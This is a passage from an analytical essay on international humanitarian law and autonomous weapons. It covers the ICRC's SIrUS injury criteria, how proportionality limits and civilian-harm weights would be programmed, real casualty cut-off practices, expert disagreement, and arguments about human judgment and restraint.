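In the 1990s, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) sponsored an attempt to turn this rule into medical criteria. The project was called SIrUS, from "superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering". Coupland (1998), in *Towards a Determination of Which Weapons Cause "Superfluous Injury or Unnecessary Suffering"*, explains how it worked. Robin Coupland, a surgeon, and a group of other experts used military publications and the ICRC's records of 26,636 wounded people to establish what ordinary bullets, shells and bombs do to the body. They proposed that a weapon violates the rule if its design foreseeably leads to any of the following:

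1. a specific disease, abnormal physical or mental state, permanent disability or disfigurement
2. the death of more than 25% of victims in the field, or more than 5% in hospital
3. grade 3 wounds, the most severe grade in the Red Cross classification
4. effects for which there is no recognized and proven treatment

The group set the death rates slightly above those of ordinary weapons. In the ICRC's hospitals, 4.0% of patients with fragment wounds and 4.6% of those with bullet wounds died, compared with 18.6% of those with burns. Bullets caused grade 3 wounds in 9.9% of cases, so the third criterion only makes sense for weapons that cause them more often.

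The criteria fit the weapons that states had already banned. For example, blinding lasers meet the first and fourth criteria, and exploding bullets meet the second and third. This suggests the group had measured something people care about. But because the baseline came from existing weapons, an ordinary rifle was bound to pass, however much suffering it causes.

McClelland, who reviewed weapons for the British Army, reports that the main objection was legal. The criteria left out military necessity, so the project provided "only half the equation". Nobody can judge whether suffering is unnecessary without knowing what military purpose it served. Coupland had already run into this problem with anti-tank and anti-ship weapons. These weapons kill so many of the crew that they seem to meet the second criterion, but Coupland exempted them because armies need them.

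Other critics attacked the medical evidence or the ICRC's motives. In *Annual Report on International Efforts to Prohibit Military Small Arms*, W. Hays Parks (2001) accused the ICRC of trying to take decisions about the legality of weapons away from governments. Parks was a US Army lawyer who had represented the United States in the talks, so he was hardly neutral.

The ICRC had softened its proposal by 1999. It now asked states to find out whether a weapon's design caused any of these effects, weigh them against the weapon's military usefulness, and consider whether other lawful means could achieve the same purpose. This added the military usefulness missing from the earlier proposal, but states no longer had a number they could use to settle the matter.

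According to Daoust's *ICRC Expert Meeting on Legal Reviews of Weapons and the SIrUS Project* (2001), experts from at least 20 states, including the United States, Russia and China, discussed the project in Switzerland in January 2001. Even Daoust and colleagues, who included Coupland, acknowledge that the meeting did not broadly accept the project's specific proposals. Parks says the ICRC then let the project die. McClelland nonetheless credits it with reviving interest in weapons reviews, and the meeting led to the ICRC's *A Guide to the Legal Review of New Weapons*.

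The project's approach may suit autonomous weapons better than it suited rifles. Coupland considered only the effects of a weapon's design, such as the energy of a bullet, and left out those that depend on its user, such as whether a sniper hits the head. In Surrender Bot the software does the aiming, so whether the laser hits a leg or a forehead is an effect of the design that reviewers can measure in simulations.

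If the robot regularly severed legs, it would probably meet the criterion on permanent disability, as mines that blow off a foot do. The restricted version, which either kills instantly or waits, would do even worse on deaths because it would kill nearly everyone it hit. It would also conflict with the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868, which condemned arms that make death inevitable. Schuller thought this version would avoid the problem of unnecessary suffering, but on these criteria it might be the harder one to approve. Reviewers could count the deaths and lost legs per hundred surrenders, but they would still have to decide how many were acceptable.

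## What do people still decide when a legal limit is a number?

Proportionality looks more like arithmetic than any other rule of IHL, because it compares expected civilian harm with military advantage. Schuller thinks a rational standard for "excessive" harm is attainable, even though people cannot agree on the threshold. Attacking an orphanage to kill one enemy soldier on its roof would clearly be excessive. At the other extreme, he says, an army that refused any attack in which a civilian might die would be sure to lose. People can argue endlessly about the cases in between, and armies could tolerate that disagreement while commanders made the decision.

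Programmers have to set the limit before the weapon's first attack. Schuller thought designers might one day have to specify exactly which people a machine may kill for the sake of a military advantage. But in 2019 he thought that time had not yet come, and he settled for a general standard.

A single word can change the limit a programmer sets. In his summary of the rules, Schuller writes that civilian harm may not be "clearly excessive", but Additional Protocol I, as he quotes it elsewhere, says only "excessive". The Rome Statute, the treaty behind the International Criminal Court, uses "clearly excessive" to define a war crime. A commander can therefore break the Protocol's rule without committing the crime, by causing harm that is excessive but not clearly so. Schuller may not have meant anything by the extra word, but a programmer who worked from his summary would set the limit too high.

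### Limits and weights

Suppose a weapon can make one of two attacks. (All the figures are invented.) Attack A has a military value of 10 and is expected to kill 5 civilians. Attack B has a military value of 9 and is expected to kill none.

If the program maximizes military value under a hard limit of five expected deaths, it picks A, because five expected deaths and none are equally acceptable under that limit.

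Programmers could instead subtract something for each death:

score = V - wD

Here V is the military value, D is the expected number of civilian deaths, and w is the weight given to each death. If w is 0.5, A scores 7.5 and B scores 9, so the program picks B. If w is 0.1, A scores 9.5 and the program picks A. The two attacks tie when w is 0.2. Anyone who sets w below 0.2 has accepted five expected civilian deaths for one extra unit of military value, even if they didn't think of it that way.

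The effect of the weight also depends on the scale used to rate military value. If officers rated it out of 100 instead of 10, A would be worth 100 and B 90. A weight of 0.5 would then give A 97.5 and B 90, so the program would switch to A even though nobody had changed the weight. The weight also doesn't limit expected deaths. At 0.5, an attack worth 100 would still have a positive score with 199 expected deaths. Designers can add a hard limit to prevent this, but people would have to choose that number too.

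Two attacks with the same expected number of deaths can also carry different risks of a catastrophe. An attack that will certainly kill five people and one with a 5% chance of killing 100 both have an expected toll of five. Schuller's order "Do not kill more than five civilians" seems to limit actual deaths, but no program can guarantee that limit will hold. Somebody has to decide whether to limit the expected number of deaths or the chance of killing more than five, and these limits can permit different attacks.

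### Casualty limits in practice

Armed forces have set numerical limits for human commanders. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the United States used a casualty cut-off value of 30, which meant that commanders needed approval from the defense secretary, Donald Rumsfeld, for any air strike that planners expected to kill more than 30 civilians. That July, The New York Times reported that commanders had proposed more than 50 such strikes and that Rumsfeld had approved them all.

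That number determined who decided whether to strike. Staying under it did not make a strike lawful, since even three deaths could be excessive if the target had little military value. The defense secretary can't approve a strike by a weapon that is out of contact, so its designers would have to either forbid it to exceed that number or let it do so without approval.

*Gaza Exposes the Limits and Dangers of IHL's Proportionality Rule* (JURIST, 2025) reports that the Israeli military loosened its rules immediately after the Hamas attack of October 7, 2023, letting mid-level commanders order attacks that put up to 20 civilians at risk. Israel denies that it approves civilian deaths by category. In April 2024, its military responded to similar reports by saying that it assesses the expected advantage and civilian harm for each target individually and does not attack when the harm would be excessive.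 An officer could do this under a ceiling of 20, but only by continuing to weigh each case below the ceiling instead of treating 20 as an allowance.

The count itself may be inaccurate. A Just Security article describes how Israeli intelligence officers estimated the number of people in a building. The military divided Gaza into 620 sectors and compared phone use in each with prewar levels. If half of a neighborhood's people seemed to have left, officers assumed that a building that once housed ten people now held five. They typically did not watch the building to check.

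Suppose each building housed one family of ten, and half the families left. The buildings would then hold an average of five people, so the estimate for each would be five, but each would hold either ten or none. With a limit of five, commanders could strike any of these buildings, and half of the strikes would hit a family of ten. A program that used the same estimate would make the same mistake faster.

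### What experts disagree about

Statman, Sulitzeanu-Kenan and colleagues (2020), in *Unreliable protection*, tested how reliably people apply the rule. According to the Israel Democracy Institute's *Study Reveals*, they questioned 289 academics from 11 countries who work on the law or ethics of war, 234 US and Israeli officers, and 960 US citizens. Each participant read two wartime scenarios and judged how much civilian harm would be legitimate.

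The researchers examined whether respondents gave similar answers, took relevant facts into account, and resisted bias. Unlike the laypeople, the academics and officers responded well to the relevant facts and understood the principle in the abstract. But neither group of experts came reasonably close to agreeing. Israeli officers tolerated fewer civilian deaths than American officers.

Sulitzeanu-Kenan calls the missing number a coefficient, which would convert an attack's military value into a permitted number of deaths. "Nobody can actually say what this number should be", he told the Israel Democracy Institute. In the example above, the coefficient is 1/w if an attack's score must not fall below zero, so a weight of 0.5 permits two deaths for each unit of value and a weight of 0.1 permits ten.

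This is good evidence for Schuller's claim that people cannot agree on where to draw the line. It gives less support to his view that a rational standard can be reached, although the experts did respond to the same considerations. Officers in a real headquarters might agree more than the participants did, because they would have more information than a scenario provides and colleagues to argue with.

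A follow-up article, *In Bello Proportionality* (2022), concludes that the disagreement casts serious doubt on experts' ability to give practical guidance. It suggests approaching proportionality through virtue ethics, which judges conduct by the character it expresses. That may help to train officers, but it gives a programmer little specific guidance. Amichai Cohen of the Israel Democracy Institute would rather focus on what armies do before they decide to attack and how they investigate the harm afterward. Reviewers could also check both when a machine is involved.

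A program would at least be consistent, since all copies of it would give the same answer to the same case, but experts disagree about the number it would be applying.

### A design that computes proportionality

In *Designing International Humanitarian Law into military autonomous devices* (2022), Kwik, Zurek and van Engers sketched how a machine could do the whole calculation, but they have not built one. The system would list the possible attacks, predict the results of each with their probabilities, and score the results for military advantage and civilian harm. Neural networks could do much of this work. Separate, explicit rules would then apply the legal tests, so that people could see why an attack had passed or failed.

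The test for proportionality is

IH/MA ≤ p

IH is the incidental harm to civilians, MA is the military advantage, and p is the threshold above which harm is excessive. Kwik and colleagues don't give a value for p, which is the same quantity as Sulitzeanu-Kenan's missing coefficient.

Human annotators would also rate possible results for each value at stake, such as military advantage or civilian life, and the system would learn to extend their ratings to new cases. Suppose five officers are asked how many civilian deaths would be acceptable in some attack, and they answer 0, 2, 5, 20 and 100. A program that learns by minimizing the squares of its errors will settle on the mean, 25.4, while one that minimizes the absolute size of its errors will settle on the median, 5. Engineers usually treat the choice between these error measures as technical, but here it changes the acceptable number of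 deaths by a factor of about five.

The order of the tests can matter just as much. Besides proportionality, the design has a test for minimizing harm, which favors the attack with the lowest ratio of harm to advantage. The ratio is 0.5 for attack A and 0 for attack B, so only B passes. Commanders also set a minimum for what an attack must achieve, and if that minimum is 9.5, only A passes. Kwik and colleagues describe separate filters and require an attack to pass all of them, so the weapon would not attack. If engineers applied the commander's minimum first, only A would be left. It would then pass the test for minimizing harm, and the weapon would carry it out if p were at least 0.5.

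Under the law, attackers must minimize civilian harm as far as feasible, but they may reject a precaution that would sacrifice too much military advantage. Somebody still has to decide whether the difference between 9 and 10 is too much, and in this design the answer could depend on how an engineer connected two pieces of software.

### Should the machine do better than a reasonable commander?

Hua treats Schuller's test of reasonable predictability as a minimum and argues that machines should meet a higher standard. IHL requires commanders to do only what is feasible, partly because nobody can search for the least harmful option during combat. Software can compare many options, so Hua argues that more is feasible for a machine. Hua concludes that designers should make the machine maximize the probability of complying with the law wherever they can. Hua derives this requirement from military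 necessity, which forbids harm beyond what is needed to weaken the enemy.

The argument seems to favor attack B over attack A, but people must say what counts as a breach before a program can maximize its chance of complying with a rule. If they tell it to minimize civilian deaths instead, its best option is never to fire. Hua expects the extra programming to cost very little. That may be true, but the program would still need a figure for p.

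Hua also faults Schuller for considering only how a weapon interacts with the battlefield, not with its operators. Operators may trust a machine even when it is obviously malfunctioning (automation bias), or overrule it because a good decision looks strange. In Hua's example, a weapon selects a strike that would kill ten civilians, and its supervisor switches to another target that seems more lawful. (Hua writes that fewer than ten civilians then die, but the argument only works if more than ten do.) Hua would therefore test each weapon with different operators as well as in different battles.

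This criticism is fair, since both of Schuller's hypothetical weapons work without an operator. His test can accommodate it, because people can also predict what an operator will do. That may be difficult, though. *Programmed to Obey* (Shany and Shereshevsky, 2025) cites an experiment in which members of the public trusted highly trained people more than highly trained AI, but trusted less-trained AI more than less-trained people.

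Others doubt that software should recommend these judgments at all. Jessica Dorsey, in a paper published by HCSS (2025), a research institute in The Hague, warns that decision-support tools may reduce proportionality to numerical computation and weaken commanders' ability to judge. A commander has to ask what destroying this bridge would contribute to this operation, whereas a trained program calculates how closely the case resembles others that people have scored. On this view, IHL requires the commander to reason about the specific case, which a program does not do even if it produces the same answers.

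Schuller would probably reply that lawyers judge a weapon more by its effects than by the process behind them. But he also holds that evaluating whether an attack is lawful is "by definition a human task". These views are consistent only if people have already done that evaluation by the time they set the numbers. He could therefore accept a program that applies a commander's judgment about a known set of targets, but he would find it harder to accept one whose threshold nobody had chosen with a particular war in mind.

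### The freedom not to attack

Shany and Shereshevsky object to autonomous weapons even if the weapons follow the law better than soldiers do. IHL permits attacks on lawful targets but never requires them. They retell George Orwell's story of an enemy soldier in the Spanish Civil War who ran along a trench half dressed, holding up his trousers. Orwell could lawfully have shot at him but didn't feel like it. Shany and Shereshevsky think human dignity depends partly on the possibility of such restraint, both for the soldier who may refuse to fire and for the enemy who may hope to be spared. They fear that machines would always use all the force the law allows against every lawful target.

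The two attacks show how this could happen. A limit of five deaths forbids a commander from launching an attack that would exceed it, but the commander is still free to hold back from an attack that wouldn't. A program that maximizes military value will attack whenever the limit allows it.

Shany and Shereshevsky concede that their argument could fail if machines greatly reduced the harm of war. It would also be weaker, they concede, if designers could build in more restraint than the law requires, although they see few signs that states plan to. Some restraint would be easy to program, such as a ban on attacking retreating troops or a cap on the number of attacks in a day. But a commander who sets such rules is still deciding about kinds of cases, and the rules would miss a reason for restraint that nobody had foreseen, such as the sight of an enemy soldier holding up his trousers as he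 runs.

The objection is weaker for submarine warfare. The captain of a crewed submarine cannot see the people aboard the enemy vessel either, so replacing the captain with Schuller's submarine hunter removes fewer chances for mercy than sending a robot into a building would. But the captain could still decide to let the enemy go.

Decision-support tools are different, according to Shany and Shereshevsky, because the person who receives a recommendation can still refuse it. They count this as a real choice even if automation bias is strong, just as courts hold soldiers responsible for what they do under pressure. Their view seems too generous when an officer has only seconds for each target, because the officer may never learn anything about the target that would be a reason to refuse.

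### Decisions made earlier

A post on the ICRC's law and policy blog, "Autonomous control is human control", comes closest to Schuller's view, though the ICRC does not treat its blog posts as its official position. The post describes an autonomous weapon as a computer running software that people wrote, so the choice is between a person's decision during the attack and a process that people defined earlier. People may still pick individual targets, or they may make only "broader, more policy-like decisions" and leave the software to apply them.

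The people who write a policy have more time than a commander under fire, and they can consult lawyers and test the policy on thousands of simulated attacks. But they know less about any particular attack, and if they give civilian lives too little weight, the mistake affects every attack by every copy of the weapon, not just the attacks under one commander's control.

Designers should therefore avoid fixing numbers that depend on facts they don't have. Additional Protocol I refers to the "concrete and direct" advantage of an attack, and an engineer cannot know years ahead how much advantage destroying a particular bridge will bring. Someone who knows the operation has to supply that value. Designers can make the weapon prompt for it and leave out any convenient default that everyone would keep.

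Reviewing lawyers need to know who chose each weight and limit, and why. They can also ask engineers to vary the numbers and list the attacks that change from forbidden to permitted. Moving w from 0.3 to 0.2 needs little debate if it changes hardly anything, but it raises a legal question if it adds 400 deaths in a simulated campaign. For weapons that learn, the replies under the ICRC post leave open whether lawyers would have to review each significant new behavior or could review the learning process itself.

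Commanders have to decide whether numbers chosen for one kind of war suit the one they are fighting. They must also cancel an attack if they learn that the facts behind it have changed. They cannot do this once a submarine is out of contact, so they have to judge before launch how long their information will stay accurate.

The US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09, as revised in January 2023, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a person to approve each attack, and it sets no figure for acceptable civilian deaths and no method for choosing one. Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons that would use lethal force against people, once before development and again before fielding. If machine learning changes how a system operates, the system must be tested again, which would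 make it hard to field Surrender Bot with its learning switched on.
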